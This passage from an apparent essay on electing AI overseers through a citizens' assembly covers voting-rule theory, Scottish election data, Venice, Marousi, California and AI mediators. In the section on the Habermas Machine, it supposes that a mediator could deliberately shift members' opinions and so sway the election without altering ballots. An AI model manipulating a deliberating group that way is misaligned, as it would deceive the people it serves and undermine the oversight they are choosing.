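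Composition consistency is a stricter axiom that closes the gap. It requires the rule to treat each set of clones as one candidate, pick the winning set, and then apply the same rule within that set. Engineer 2 would then win by nine votes to three. STV and most other rules known to be independent of clones fail this axiom, but Berker and colleagues identify a variant of the Ranked Pairs method that satisfies it. These results all concern single-winner elections.

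For committees, the theorist Douglas Woodall split the idea into two conditions. Replacing a candidate with several clones should not help any outsider win ("clone-no-help") and should not make any outsider lose ("clone-no-harm"). Woodall observed that the second condition is incompatible with proportionality. Reversing the first example in this section proves it. With a1, b1, b2, c1 and c2 on the list, all five win. If a2 and a3 then join as clones of a1, the fifty are entitled to two seats, so one of the b- or c-candidates must lose. A proportional rule has to let a large group gain seats by putting up enough candidates.

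Brubach, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, tested how much clones matter. They added an artificial clone of one candidate at a time, next to the original, to the ballots from 999 Scottish council elections and recounted them under various rules. The table gives the number of elections in which at least one clone had each effect, when the clone ranked above the original on about half the ballots and below it on the rest.

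| Rule | Cloning a loser elects that loser but not the clone | Cloning a winner makes both lose | Cloning a winner elects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| STV, Scottish version | 0 | 0 | 259 |
| Expanding approvals rule | 408 to 669 | 2 to 10 | 538 to 656 |
| Bloc voting | 136 | 89 | 990 |
| Single non-transferable vote | 0 | 793 | 301 |

Bloc voting counts as many of each voter's top choices as there are seats and weights them equally, while the single non-transferable vote counts only first choices. The ranges for the expanding approvals rule come from two ways of treating candidates a voter did not rank.

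Under the expanding approvals rule, a losing candidate could have gained a seat in at least 40% of these elections by recruiting a lookalike. This is a serious weakness, although of the rules for ranked ballots described earlier, this one satisfies the strongest proportionality axiom. The rule counts each voter's first choice as an approval, then their top two, then their top three. A lookalike pushes rivals one place further down many ballots, so they receive approvals later.

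STV never rewarded a loser for recruiting a clone. Cloning a winner elected both candidates in 259 elections, but this is less troubling than it looks. In 191 elections, the clone won a seat even when it ranked just below the original on every ballot. So in about a fifth of all the elections, some group of voters could have elected a second candidate of the same kind if one had stood. The fifty lose their seats in the same way when a2 and a3 are missing from the list.

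Real clones are seldom as close to perfect as these artificial ones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) measures how far two candidates are from being perfect clones by the share of voters who do not rank them next to each other. None of 1,070 Scottish elections contained a perfect pair. Of the pairs that at least 80% of voters ranked next to each other, 99.4% came from the same party. Perfect clones were much more common when there were few voters. They appeared in 22 of 48 figure skating competitions and in 36.5% of 2,581 deliberation rounds in which five people ranked four statements written by the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. Random rankings of that size would produce them 17.3% of the time.

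A hundred members ranking overseers would rarely produce a pair of perfect clones, so a guarantee for near-clones would matter more, but in theory none exists. Delemazure proves that no single-winner rule can provide one if it follows the majority when two candidates remain. Suppose 50 members rank x, y, z, another 50 rank z, y, x, and one ranks x, z, y. All but one rank x and y next to each other, so the two are near-clones. If x wins and then withdraws, y should win instead, but z beats y by 51 votes to 50. Similar contradictions arise if y or z wins.

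The rules do better than that in practice. For pairs of candidates in the Scottish data that at least 80% of voters ranked together, the single-seat version of STV met the axiom's standard 94% of the time, while counting only first choices met it 84% of the time. In the deliberation data, the figures were 85% and 73%.

### Ballots that carry more information

Approval ballots let the decoys in because they don't record how strongly members support each candidate, so one remedy is to ask members to rank the candidates. If the fifty rank a1, a2 and a3 above everyone else, proportionality for solid coalitions guarantees them two of the three, however many tolerable candidates are added to the list. Under STV the decoys would start with no first choices and be eliminated without affecting the result. The guarantee weakens if the decoys attract first choices. If eleven of the fifty rank a decoy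 first, only 39 members still form a solid coalition, and they are guaranteed just one seat. Approval ballots with PAV looked like the simpler choice for a new institution as long as the list was sound, but if a developer can add names to it, ranked ballots with STV seem safer.

Members could also vote against candidates. An approval ballot doesn't show whether a voter dislikes a candidate or is indifferent, as Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes*. They offer two ways to count opposition. The first treats keeping out a disliked candidate as worth as much to a voter as electing a favourite, so a group that blocks candidates may be entitled to fewer seats. In the second, opponents impose a "virtual tax" that makes a candidate harder for supporters to elect. If the thirty and the twenty opposed the decoys,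 the tax would favour a1, a2 and a3.

But the tax would also fall on c1 and c2 if the other eighty members opposed them, and those two are the most likely to be opposed, since they want to stop training runs that others support. The first method has a different weakness. Kraiczy and colleagues found that voters can waste influence on blocking candidates who had no chance of winning. A developer could exploit this by adding a few widely hated people to the list so that its critics use up their influence blocking them.

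Vetoes have similar drawbacks. In *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026) argue that when a whole committee affects everyone, no group should have to accept too many members it dislikes. A committee passes their test if the losing candidates would form a proportional committee when every ballot is reversed. With three decoys added, five of the ten candidates must lose. If the thirty and the twenty all rank the decoys last, they make up two and a half quotas in the reversed election, so at least two of the decoys must lose.

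The same test can shut out a minority. If the eighty members outside the c-camp all rank c1 and c2 last, they make up four quotas in the upside-down election, so both c-candidates must lose. But the twenty members of the c-camp rank c1 and c2 first and make up a full quota, so the ordinary axiom guarantees them a seat, and no board can satisfy both requirements.

The version of the proportional veto for approval ballots also depends on the length of the list. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) gives veto power to groups that are both large and "flexible", where flexibility is the share of candidates that a voter approves. Adding three decoys lowers the flexibility of each of the twenty from two in seven to two in ten, even though they still approve the same two candidates. For a board meant to give worried minorities a voice, rankings are the better way to collect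 more information.

### Shortlists

If a hundred people apply, someone has to shorten the list before members can study it. Doing this by total approvals would defeat the purpose of using a proportional rule in the final vote. Suppose organisers want to shortlist eight of the ten candidates in the decoy example. They would take the six candidates approved by the fifty members, with 50 approvals each, and b1 and b2, with 30 each. This would exclude c1 and c2, which have only 20 each. Axioms applied to the final vote cover only the shortlisted candidates, so they would not reveal the exclusion. Decoys can therefore keep other candidates off the ballot as well as beat them in the final vote. Using PAV to choose the shortlist would keep at least one of c1 and c2.

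Gong, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Unified Framework of Multi-Stage Multi-Winner Voting* that if the rule used at each stage of shortlisting always elects any candidate whom a full quota of voters ranks first, so does the whole process. Suppose 30 candidates are cut to ten and then to five. A candidate with 20 first choices needs only ten of them to survive the first cut, and cannot lose first choices as other candidates leave. The guarantee does not help a group whose first choices divide evenly between two people.

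Gong and colleagues show that voting in stages violates both committee monotonicity and support monotonicity for a broad class of rules that score candidates by rank. Extra support can change who is eliminated at an earlier stage, as it did when c lost under STV.

AI systems could do the shortlisting instead. Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting*, on votes in which residents choose public projects. Shortlisting can take months, as it did in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which received over 1,300 proposals and shortlisted 20. The paper also describes this stage as usually obscure and poorly documented. When the researchers asked two language models, GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3, to pick out the most popular projects in six past votes, the choices were close to random. Telling the models which projects had won the previous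 time made the results worse. Predicting each project's votes from earlier ballots worked better.

The method is unsuitable for choosing overseers, even though the strongest current systems might well do better than GPT-4o mini, a small, old model. There are no earlier elections of overseers to learn from, and the method would cut c1 and c2 even if it forecast popularity perfectly.

### Candidates who resemble the voters

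The problems so far came from particular people being missing from the list or added to it, but a list can also be unrepresentative as a whole. In *Of the People*, Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe (2017) study how much an unrepresentative list harms a simple majority vote between two candidates. They place voters and candidates at points in a space of opinions and judge each candidate by their average distance to the voters.

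Suppose just under half the voters are at −1 on a line and just over half are slightly to the right of 0. One candidate is at −1 and the other is at 1. The voters near the centre are slightly closer to the candidate at 1, so that candidate wins, despite being on average three times as far from the voters as the loser. No voter is near 1, so a candidate drawn at random from the voters would never be at that position.

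When both candidates are random draws from the voters, the winner's distance from the voters is on average at most 4 − 2√2, or about 1.17, times that of the better candidate. In the worst case, about half the voters are at −1, 29% are just right of the centre and 21% are at 1. Voters elect the farther candidate only when one candidate comes from −1 and the other from 1, which happens in about 21% of draws. The winner is then about 1.83 times as far away as the loser, which raises the average ratio by 0.17. If candidates are random draws from some other population, the average ratio can reach 2.

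These figures apply when opinions lie along a line. When opinions differ in more complicated ways, the figure can still be as high as 1.5 with representative candidates, and the proven upper limit is just below 2.

The form of the ballot matters when there are more than two candidates. Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe's *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates* (2017) proves that if voters each approve a fixed share of the candidates, such as the closest third, the average loss stays below a constant however long the list is, but that the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the list if they approve only a fixed number, such as three. A limit of three marks per ballot would therefore be a poor way to simplify voting on a long list, even if the candidates represented the public well.

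Both papers study elections with a single winner and assume that voters honestly rank candidates by distance, so neither gives a guarantee for a board of five, but they do give a reason to care where candidates come from. Overseers need expertise, so organisers cannot simply draw them from the public. If most qualified people work in or near the industry, the candidate list is a sample from a different population than the public, and a fair vote can only partly correct for that.

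### Influence over who stands

Even without a veto, a developer can thin out the list by offering likely candidates jobs, research grants or early access to a new model. None of these is a bribe, and a candidate may never connect the offer with the election. Anthropic has hired one of its own trustees, though nothing suggests that it meant to influence the trust.

Persuading candidates not to stand is also much harder to detect than buying votes. If each corrupt approach has a 5% chance of being reported, as advocates of election by jury assume, the risk of being reported is about 10% for persuading a2 and a3 not to stand, against 64% for bribing twenty members. The fifty lose two seats when a2 and a3 don't stand. An auditor cannot compare the board with a longer list, because people who never stood do not appear on any list.

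Access to models may matter as much as money. To measure competence, the vetting panel might require candidates to have tested a frontier model before release. If developers decide who may run such tests, they also decide who can qualify. Landemore and Tang's doubts about evaluators whom the labs engage apply here too. A researcher whose career depends on continued access has a reason to avoid annoying the company, and will look like the best-qualified person on the list. Public bodies could reduce this dependence by arranging access themselves. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models, and that work would also give them the experience a panel might ask for.

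A strict conflict-of-interest rule is the obvious remedy for such ties, but in the example it would leave half the assembly with no candidate at all. Those fifty members trust engineers from industry, and a rule against anyone who has ever worked for an AI company would exclude a1, a2 and a3. Even if critics of the industry proposed the rule for good reasons, it would deprive these members of representation just as a developer's manipulation of the list might.

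A narrower rule could target ties that give the developer power over an overseer's future. Before taking office, candidates would sell their shares, give up any current pay from the company, and agree not to work for it for some years after leaving. Their past employment would be made public so that members could consider it. Some good people would still refuse these terms, especially the ban on later employment, so the job would have to pay enough to make up for the ban. Disclosure alone would be weaker, because members cannot use it to choose between candidates who all have similar ties.

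### Keeping the list open

The best protection against a distorted candidate list is to let the people who vote also nominate. The number of signatures a nomination needs should be based on the quota for a seat. If it needed 25, the 20 members who favour c1 and c2 would be entitled to a seat but unable to nominate anyone.

Suppose instead that a nomination needs ten signatures and each member may sign only once. The assembly can then nominate at most ten people, and the twenty can nominate two. The limit also helps separate candidates whom members strongly support from those they merely tolerate, which approval ballots do not. The fifty might approve of t1, t2 and t3, but few of them would use their only signature on any of the three. Three decoys would need 30 signatures, which a developer would struggle to collect without real supporters in the assembly.

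Members may not know many suitable people, so outside nominations are still useful. A public petition, like the one in Frazier's plan, would bring in names that no member had heard of. But a company with a marketing budget could collect 100,000 signatures far more easily than an independent academic could. It seems better to let anyone suggest names but require members' signatures before a name reaches the ballot.

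Vetting also needs limits. One option is to cap the number of strikes, as California does for the applicant pool of its redistricting commission. The cap determines how many candidates each camp needs. If a developer may strike two names, a camp entitled to one seat needs three candidates to be sure that one remains. If the camp has twenty members with one signature each, the threshold can be at most six signatures, and the full list could have up to 16 names.

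Vetting people after the vote may be better. Members would choose from everyone nominated, and the panel would then examine only the five winners, giving written reasons for any rejection. If it rejected c1, the PAV rule for filling vacancies would give the seat to c2. This would save work and let everyone see how a rejection changes the result and whom it affects. The drawbacks are delay and the embarrassment of a public rejection, which might discourage some people from standing. The panel could reduce both by checking formal requirements, such as citizenship or a clean criminal record, before the vote.

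The last safeguard is an option to reopen nominations, which many British student unions include on their ballots. In a committee election, it can work like an extra candidate whom nobody can strike from the list. Suppose c1 and c2 are missing and the twenty approve only "reopen nominations". They are a full quota, so the axioms now guarantee that this option wins a seat. PAV elects a1, a2, a3, b1 and the reopening option, which leaves one seat empty until new candidates come forward. If a2 and a3 are missing, the ballot needs more than one copy of the option so that the fifty can hold two seats open.

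If the assembly then filled the empty seat by a fresh majority vote, the other eighty members could choose one more person they liked. The rule for vacancies is better because it would give the seat to a new candidate whom only the twenty approve.

Opponents of oversight could use the same option to keep seats empty. Twenty of them could block one seat, though an empty seat would do less harm than a hostile overseer who warned the developer of inspections. Allowing only one reopening would stop them from blocking it indefinitely, but it would also let a developer win by keeping good candidates away twice. Allowing a second reopening, and paying an independent body to search for candidates between the two, would make that harder.

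## What recorded elections and past selections by lot show

The theorems and worked examples show what can go wrong in an election, but not how often. The best evidence on that comes from Scotland, which has elected its local councillors by STV since 2007. Researchers have the anonymous ballots from more than a thousand of these elections. A typical ward has six to nine candidates for three or four seats, about as many as an election for a board of overseers would have, but thousands of people vote in it rather than a hundred.

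### Monotonicity failures in Scottish elections

McCune and Graham-Squire (2023), in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, searched the ballots of 1,079 elections, of which 1,049 filled more than one seat. They found at least one of four kinds of anomaly in 62 elections (5.7%), and some of these had more than one kind.

| Anomaly | Meaning | Elections | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
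| Committee size | Someone who would win if there were fewer seats loses | 9 | 0.9% of those with several seats |
| Upward | A winner would lose if certain voters ranked them higher | 23 | 2.1% |
| Downward | A loser would win if certain voters ranked them lower | 17 | 1.6% |
| No-show | A loser would replace a winner if certain voters who prefer the loser stayed at home | 39 | 3.6% |

Testing for the first kind only takes a recount of the same ballots for fewer seats. For the others, McCune and Graham-Squire wrote programs that looked for rounds in which different ballots could change the order of winning or elimination, altered those ballots, and counted again. They believe they found nearly all the cases, but no known method is certain to find them all, so the last three rates are minimums.

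These anomalies are hypothetical. In an upward anomaly, a candidate who won a Scottish election would have lost if particular voters had ranked them higher.

In the 2017 election in Shetland's seventh ward, a single ballot caused the candidate its voter ranked last to beat the voter's second choice. The voter ranked Campbell first, Valente second and Westlake last. Campbell had exactly the 299 votes needed and won at once, so other winners' surplus votes went straight to Valente and Westlake, and Westlake finished less than three votes ahead. Without that ballot, Campbell would have been one vote short and would have received some of the surplus before passing votes on. That would have erased Westlake's lead, and Valente would have won by about a tenth of a vote.

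Anomalies are much more common in close contests. In 43 elections, three candidates were at some stage within 5% of one another, and the three included at least one eventual winner and one eventual loser. Thirteen of those elections, or 30%, had an anomaly. If assembly members spread their first choices fairly evenly over a list of unfamiliar names, such close contests could be common.

McCune and Graham-Squire doubt that anyone could exploit the anomalies on purpose, because it would take extremely good polling. This is less reassuring for an assembly, which is small and whose members spend weeks listening to one another. In a 2017 by-election in Perth, 151 people who ranked Leitch first and Barrett second could have elected Barrett by staying at home. Because they voted, Coates, their third choice, won. They were about 3% of the voters whose ballots were still in the count, which was far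 too many people to organise quietly, but the same share of a 100-member assembly is three people.

### How much the proportionality axiom demands

*Proportional Representation in Practice* (Bardal, Brill and colleagues, 2025) measured how much proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC), the usual argument for STV, restricts the outcome in 1,070 Scottish elections. In 294 of them (27.5%), every possible committee satisfied PSC. In another 592, PSC guaranteed only one seat, to one group of voters. Sequential ranked-choice voting, a method used in Utah under which a bare majority can win every seat, violated PSC in only nine elections.

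The axiom requires so little because large solid coalitions are rare, even when party labels make them more likely. In a three-seat ward in Midlothian in 2012, 2,099 people put one of the two Labour candidates first, which was over the quota of 1,711. But only 1,624 ranked both of them above everyone else, so the axiom guaranteed Labour's supporters no seats, and all 35 possible committees satisfied it. The version of EJR+ for ranked ballots ruled out 11 of them.

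Real ballots are therefore far messier than those in the earlier examples, where voters split into camps of fifty, thirty and twenty. In an assembly without parties, groups that agree completely on a set of names could be rarer still, so an auditor's finding that the board satisfied PSC might mean very little.

Bardal and colleagues propose a measure that is informative even when no group reaches the quota. They lower the quota until the committee breaks the axiom, and the lower the quota at which this happens, the better the committee. In Midlothian, STV elected one candidate each from Labour, the Scottish National Party and the Greens. This committee breaks the axiom when the quota drops to 812, because the 1,624 voters can then claim both Labour candidates. A committee with both Labour candidates and no Green satisfies the axiom until the quota drops to 671, when the Green candidate's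 first-choice supporters can claim a seat, so by this measure it is better than the committee STV elected.

The same measure distinguishes between boards in the 100-member example that PSC treats alike. If each camp ranks its own candidates first, in numerical order, the board a1, a2, a3, b1 and c1 fails when the quota drops from 20 to 15, while the board a1, a2, b1, b2 and c1 fails sooner, at 16.7. An auditor could publish this number alongside the result to give the public more information than a simple pass.

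The next table shows how often each rule achieved the best possible value in the 1,070 elections, measured first by PSC and then by the ranked version of EJR+.

| Rule | Best value for PSC | Best value for EJR+ |
|---|---|---|
| Single non-transferable vote | 901 | 752 |
| STV, Scottish version | 856 | 826 |
| Expanding approvals rule | 677 | 737 |
| Sequential ranked-choice voting | 552 | 646 |

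The expanding approvals rule satisfies the strongest axioms of the four but does worse than STV on both measures. The single non-transferable vote counts only first choices and satisfies none of the axioms that Bardal and colleagues consider, yet it does best on the first measure. A proof that a rule always avoids the worst committees is evidently a poor guide to how good its typical committee will be.

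### Why an assembly may vote differently

The single non-transferable vote probably did well largely because parties limit how many candidates they run. A party that expects to win one seat has good reason to run only one or two, so that its supporters' first choices aren't split too widely. Bardal and colleagues note that the measures then often just require the most popular candidates to win. Candidates for overseer have no party to tell them not to run. In the earlier cloning experiment on Scottish ballots, adding a lookalike of a winner could make both lose in most elections under this rule, so an assembly choosing individuals should not rely on it.

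Scottish ballots are also short. Of the 5.5 million in the data, 58% rank fewer candidates than there are seats, and 14% rank only one. Assembly members who had questioned every candidate would surely rank more. Bardal and colleagues simulated longer ballots by filling in the short ones based on patterns in other voters' rankings. Large coalitions were still uncommon, and the axiom excluded nothing in 21.8% of elections. But sequential ranked-choice voting violated the axiom 55 times, compared with nine with the original ballots, so a poor choice of rule may do more harm when voters are well informed than the Scottish record suggests.

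Party elections also differ in that anyone can judge the result by comparing each party's share of the votes with its share of the seats. As *Allocation Proportionality of OWA–Based Committee Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, ranked ballots for individuals provide no natural vote total to compare with a group's seats. The public could not easily see that a board was lopsided, so this is another reason to publish the ballots and a measure like the one above.

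Neither study covers approval ballots, so neither shows how often PAV would drop a winner when the board grows. To find out, organisers would have to collect practice ballots from assemblies, which they could easily do at the end of an assembly on any subject.

### Venice

There is much less evidence on people drawn by lot choosing an official. The few cases differ in almost everything, and the longest-lived is Venice. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, its ruling nobles chose their head of state, the Doge, in ten rounds that mixed lots and votes. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2018) lists the rounds as follows.

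| Round | Method | Outcome | Approvals each person needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 members of the Great Council | – |
| 2 | Lot | 9 of the 30 | – |
| 3 | Vote | 40 electors | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 of the 40 | – |
| 5 | Vote | 25 electors | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 of the 25 | – |
| 7 | Vote | 45 electors | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 of the 45 | – |
| 9 | Vote | 41 electors | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote | The Doge | 25 of 41 |

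A chronicle of the first election under these rules, translated in Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice*, gives the same numbers except in the fifth round, where it has eight approvals instead of nine. It describes how councillors hid slips of parchment marked "Lector" in balls of wax, and those who drew a marked ball stayed while the others left. The lots made it very hard to know in advance whom to bribe, and the votes gave the nobles' opinions some weight.

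There was no list of candidates, and in theory any noble could become Doge. But Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, count only 44 surnames among the 75 Doges elected this way. Seventy of the 75 came from families that already had a seat on the Great Council in 1297, when it largely closed its membership to new families. Letting voters choose any noble was not enough to open the office to a wider group, because the same narrow class supplied both the voters and the candidates.

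Mowbray and Gollmann calculated how the system would treat a minority, assuming that the 480 members of the council split into two loyal factions. The early rounds require large majorities. When nine electors need seven approvals, any three of them can block a choice, so a faction with three of the nine can force the other side to negotiate. A faction needs 138 supporters, or 29% of the council, to be more likely than not to have at least three of the nine electors.

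By their formulas, a faction with a fifth of the council has a 26% chance of forcing a negotiation and about a 7% chance of electing the Doge. The 7% is well below the faction's share of the votes, but under simple majority voting it would have no chance. Molinari proves that in a simpler system with one lot and one vote, a minority's chance of winning can never exceed its share of the assembly, and equals that share if the electors must be unanimous.

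Filling five overseers' seats with five separate Venetian elections would therefore be a poor way to protect a minority. If the draws were independent, the fifth of the council would have only a 31% chance of winning at least one seat. A proportional rule would guarantee it a seat if its members agreed on a candidate.

The procedure made bribery harder but not impossible. Venice also sequestered the electors, according to the published version of the same paper (Molinari 2020). The draw was the weakest point. According to Mowbray and Gollmann, a boy drew the lots from 1328, though in the chronicle an eleven-year-old was already drawing them in 1268. The boy was the first one a certain official saw after praying at St Mark's on election day. Since everyone knew where and when that would be, a faction could have trained a boy to cheat and sent him there at the right moment.

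Voting on one candidate at a time caused trouble too. In 1423 Francesco Foscari jumped from 17 approvals in one ballot to 26 in the next and became Doge. People alleged that his supporters had voted for a candidate nobody wanted, to make Foscari look like the acceptable alternative, and then switched to him. Venice later had its electors vote on all the candidates at once. An assembly should do the same, and keep the running totals secret if it needs more than one ballot.

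Venetians seem to have accepted the results. No election ever stalled, although three of the nine electors could have stalled one. But five centuries of use cannot show that the procedure was why people accepted the results. The Doge had little power, had to pay state expenses himself, and served a class whose members all had a stake in the city's stability. An AI developer would have no such stake in an assembly that chose its overseers. Venice is good evidence that a complicated mixture of lots and votes can last, but its nobles were choosing one of their own, whereas the assembly would be choosing people to oversee a rich outsider.

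### Marousi

In 2006 a group drawn by lot chose the socialist party PASOK's candidate for mayor of Marousi, a municipality near Athens. The party used deliberative polling, in which a random sample of people study and discuss an issue before giving their opinions. Stanford's *Deliberative Polling® in the Municipality of Marousi, Greece* describes this as the first time a party had used the method to choose a candidate. PASOK's leader, George Papandreou, presented it as a modern version of the lotteries of ancient Athens.

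In *Press Conference on Procedures for Selecting Mayoral Candidates* (Athens University of Economics and Business, 2006), the organisers explained that everyone with the right to vote in Marousi had the same chance of being in the sample. They did not call for volunteers. History News Network's *Lessons from Ancient Athens and Modern Greece* reports that the 160 participants received briefing material on 19 issues, from traffic to private universities, and spent ten hours deliberating and questioning six candidates. They then voted by secret ballot, and Panos Alexandris won a clear majority in the second round.

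Ten hours for 19 issues is about half an hour each, with no time set aside for judging the candidates. Residents already knew something about local traffic and rubbish collection, but few assembly members would know how to test an AI model, so an assembly would need much longer. Minorities also could not win a share of the result, since there was only one nomination.

PASOK accepted the result and nominated Alexandris. It had less to lose than a company facing unwelcome overseers, because every possible winner came from a list of six drawn up by the party's own project. According to Participedia, an online archive of public participation projects, the organisers settled on the six names during a year of planning on the party's behalf.

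In Marousi this control over the list was fairly harmless because PASOK wanted to win the mayoral election that October. A weak list would have hurt the party, and residents who disliked all six candidates could vote for someone else. But a developer gains from a weak list of overseers, and the public has no later election in which to reject them. Marousi shows that an ordinary random sample can question candidates and choose one in a weekend, but it doesn't show that the sponsor can safely supply the names.

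### California

California's redistricting commission has dealt with the sponsor's conflict of interest more directly. The commission draws the districts in which state legislators run for office, so legislators have a strong interest in who its members are, much as a developer has in the choice of its overseers. The state's Government Code gives legislators a role in the selection but limits it strictly:

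1. Citizens apply, and the law excludes those with recent political ties. For example, they must not have been a paid lobbyist or a candidate for state or federal office in the previous ten years.
2. Three state auditors, themselves drawn by lot, choose the 60 applicants they consider most qualified. Twenty are Democrats, twenty are Republicans and twenty belong to neither party.
3. The four party leaders in the legislature may each strike two names from each group of twenty.
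4. A lot picks three Democrats, three Republicans and two others from the names that remain.
5. These eight choose six more, two from each group, to complete a commission of 14.

Striking names before a lot is drawn lets leaders keep people out much more effectively than it lets them get anyone in. Suppose a leader favours one of the twenty Democrats, who has a 15% chance of being drawn before any strikes. If the leader uses both strikes on other people, that chance rises only to 16.7%, while the two people struck have no chance. Two leaders working together can strike four of the twenty, so they could exclude all four applicants who shared an outlook that both leaders disliked.

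The auditors have more control over the list than the legislators do. They cut thousands of applicants to 60, whereas all four leaders together can strike at most 24. An AI oversight board with a similar design would need auditors who were independent of the developers. This might be harder to arrange, since it is much easier to find people outside politics who can draw electoral districts than people outside frontier AI companies who can test frontier models.

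The law protects minorities only if they are defined by party registration. Democrats and Republicans have five seats each, everyone else shares four, and a final map needs three votes from each of the three groups. Other kinds of balance depend on the luck of the draw and on whom the first eight members choose for the remaining six seats. In 2020 the lot picked no Latinos among the first eight, although they were 39% of the state's population. If the pool had matched the population, this would have happened in only about 2% of draws, so the pool probably had too few Latinos. The eight then chose four Latinos for the remaining six seats.

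That correction is an advantage of letting the first members pick the rest. An assembly electing overseers could do the same by leaving a seat or two for the elected members to fill. The method worked in California because the law required the eight to consider diversity and to get support from all three groups for their choice. If a simple majority could fill the extra seats, it could use them to strengthen its position.

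Californians have mostly accepted the commission's work. In 2012 opponents of its state senate map forced a referendum, and about 72% voted to keep the map. But in November 2025 about 64% of voters approved a plan to set aside the commission's congressional map until after the 2030 census and use one that suited the Democratic majority in the legislature. The plan's supporters wanted to offset a new map in Texas that favoured Republicans, and did not argue that the commission had drawn its districts unfairly.

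Developers could make a similar argument against their overseers. If a rival company or country faced no such limits, a developer could praise the assembly, accept its choice as fair, and still ask to suspend the board until the race ended. California's legislators had to put their request to the voters because the state constitution sets out the commission's powers. Overseers whose powers rest on a company's own charter would not have that protection.

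## Experiments with AI mediators and AI delegates

Venice, Marousi and California chose people without AI. The evidence on how AI systems affect deliberation comes from experiments, nearly all of them conducted since 2023. In most of these, participants try to agree on a text or divide money, so the results are only indirect evidence about electing overseers.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They recruited 5,734 people in the UK for a series of studies. Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Members never talked to one another but each wrote a short opinion in private, and the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, turned the opinions into several draft statements for the group. Members ranked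 the drafts, criticised the winning draft in writing, and then ranked a set of revised drafts.

The machine selects its drafts through a simulated election. One language model writes candidate statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The machine then combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that satisfies independence of clones, so near-identical drafts cannot split the vote. This AI mediator therefore contains something like an AI delegate for each member, although the members themselves vote on its output.

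The researchers also formed 75 groups of six and made one person in each the mediator, with some training and a bonus for writing popular statements. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, but no better at including the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs, so the experiment does not show how the machine would compare with the professional facilitators that assemblies normally hire.

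The discussions also changed people's opinions. The gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. Groups did converge in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may explain the convergence more than the AI does.

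Convergence is good for a group that has to agree on a text, but it should be monitored in an assembly that elects a proportional board. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and minorities in 20% to 26%. The statements gave minority opinions at least proportional weight. Where opinions differed, the minority averaged 29% of the group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the written criticism. The researchers also found no sign that groups moved towards the majority because more of the statements leaned that way.

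In a final study, 200 people chosen to match the UK population took part in a virtual citizens' assembly. They met for three one-hour sessions and heard no expert evidence. On five of nine questions, there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not move. In an assembly of 100, a 15-point change equals 15 members, or three-quarters of the quota for one of five seats. A mediator that could cause such a change on purpose could influence the election result without altering any ballots.

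*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, reports no new experiment but examines how the machine's internal election could be unfair. For instance, the predicted rankings might be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, so the paper suggests letting members see and correct the predictions. The 2024 machine also had no mechanism for producing a representative range of drafts, and only avoided exact duplicates. If every draft leaves out a minority's view, a fair count of the rankings cannot put it back, just as a proportional rule cannot elect c1 and c2 once they are off the ballot.

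For large groups, they also propose seating a thousand residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a common statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters. People could check the statements at every level, which is an advantage, but the method could easily lose a minority's view. Suppose a fifth of the residents share a view and are spread evenly, two to a table. If each table's statement follows its majority, their view disappears in the first round. If the majority also decides at the later levels, a different seating plan could let a minority control the final statement. It would need only six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 out of 1,000. An assembly of 100 can avoid the problem, because current models can read all its members' opinions at once.

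### Statements that nobody has to nominate

The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that everyone can accept. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead produces a slate of several statements, which may contradict one another, and uses a proportionality axiom to choose them. Any statement that someone could write on the subject is a candidate.

The axiom of balanced justified representation requires assigning each person to one statement in the slate, in equal groups, so 100 people and five statements give 20 people per statement. The slate fails if at least 20 people all rate some other statement at or above a certain level and each rates their assigned statement below that level.

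The balance matters because a slate can satisfy ordinary justified representation and still mislead readers. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a sequel with the same main title as the original paper, gives the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each side would satisfy the ordinary axiom, but a reader would think the group was evenly divided. The balanced version requires nine-tenths of the slate's length to go to the larger side.

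To build the slate, a language model first looks for the statement with the highest twentieth-highest rating. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, removes them, and repeats the search for the remaining 80. If the model does this perfectly, the slate always satisfies the axiom. Suppose 20 people had a valid complaint, because they all rate some missing statement at 6 or more and the ones they were assigned below 6. In the first round in which any of them received a statement, all 20 were still present, so the missing statement's twentieth-highest rating was at least 6. The statement the model chose must have done at least as well, so everyone who received it rates it at 6 or more. At least one of them belongs to the complaining group, whose members all rate their assigned statements below 6, so the complaint can't be valid.

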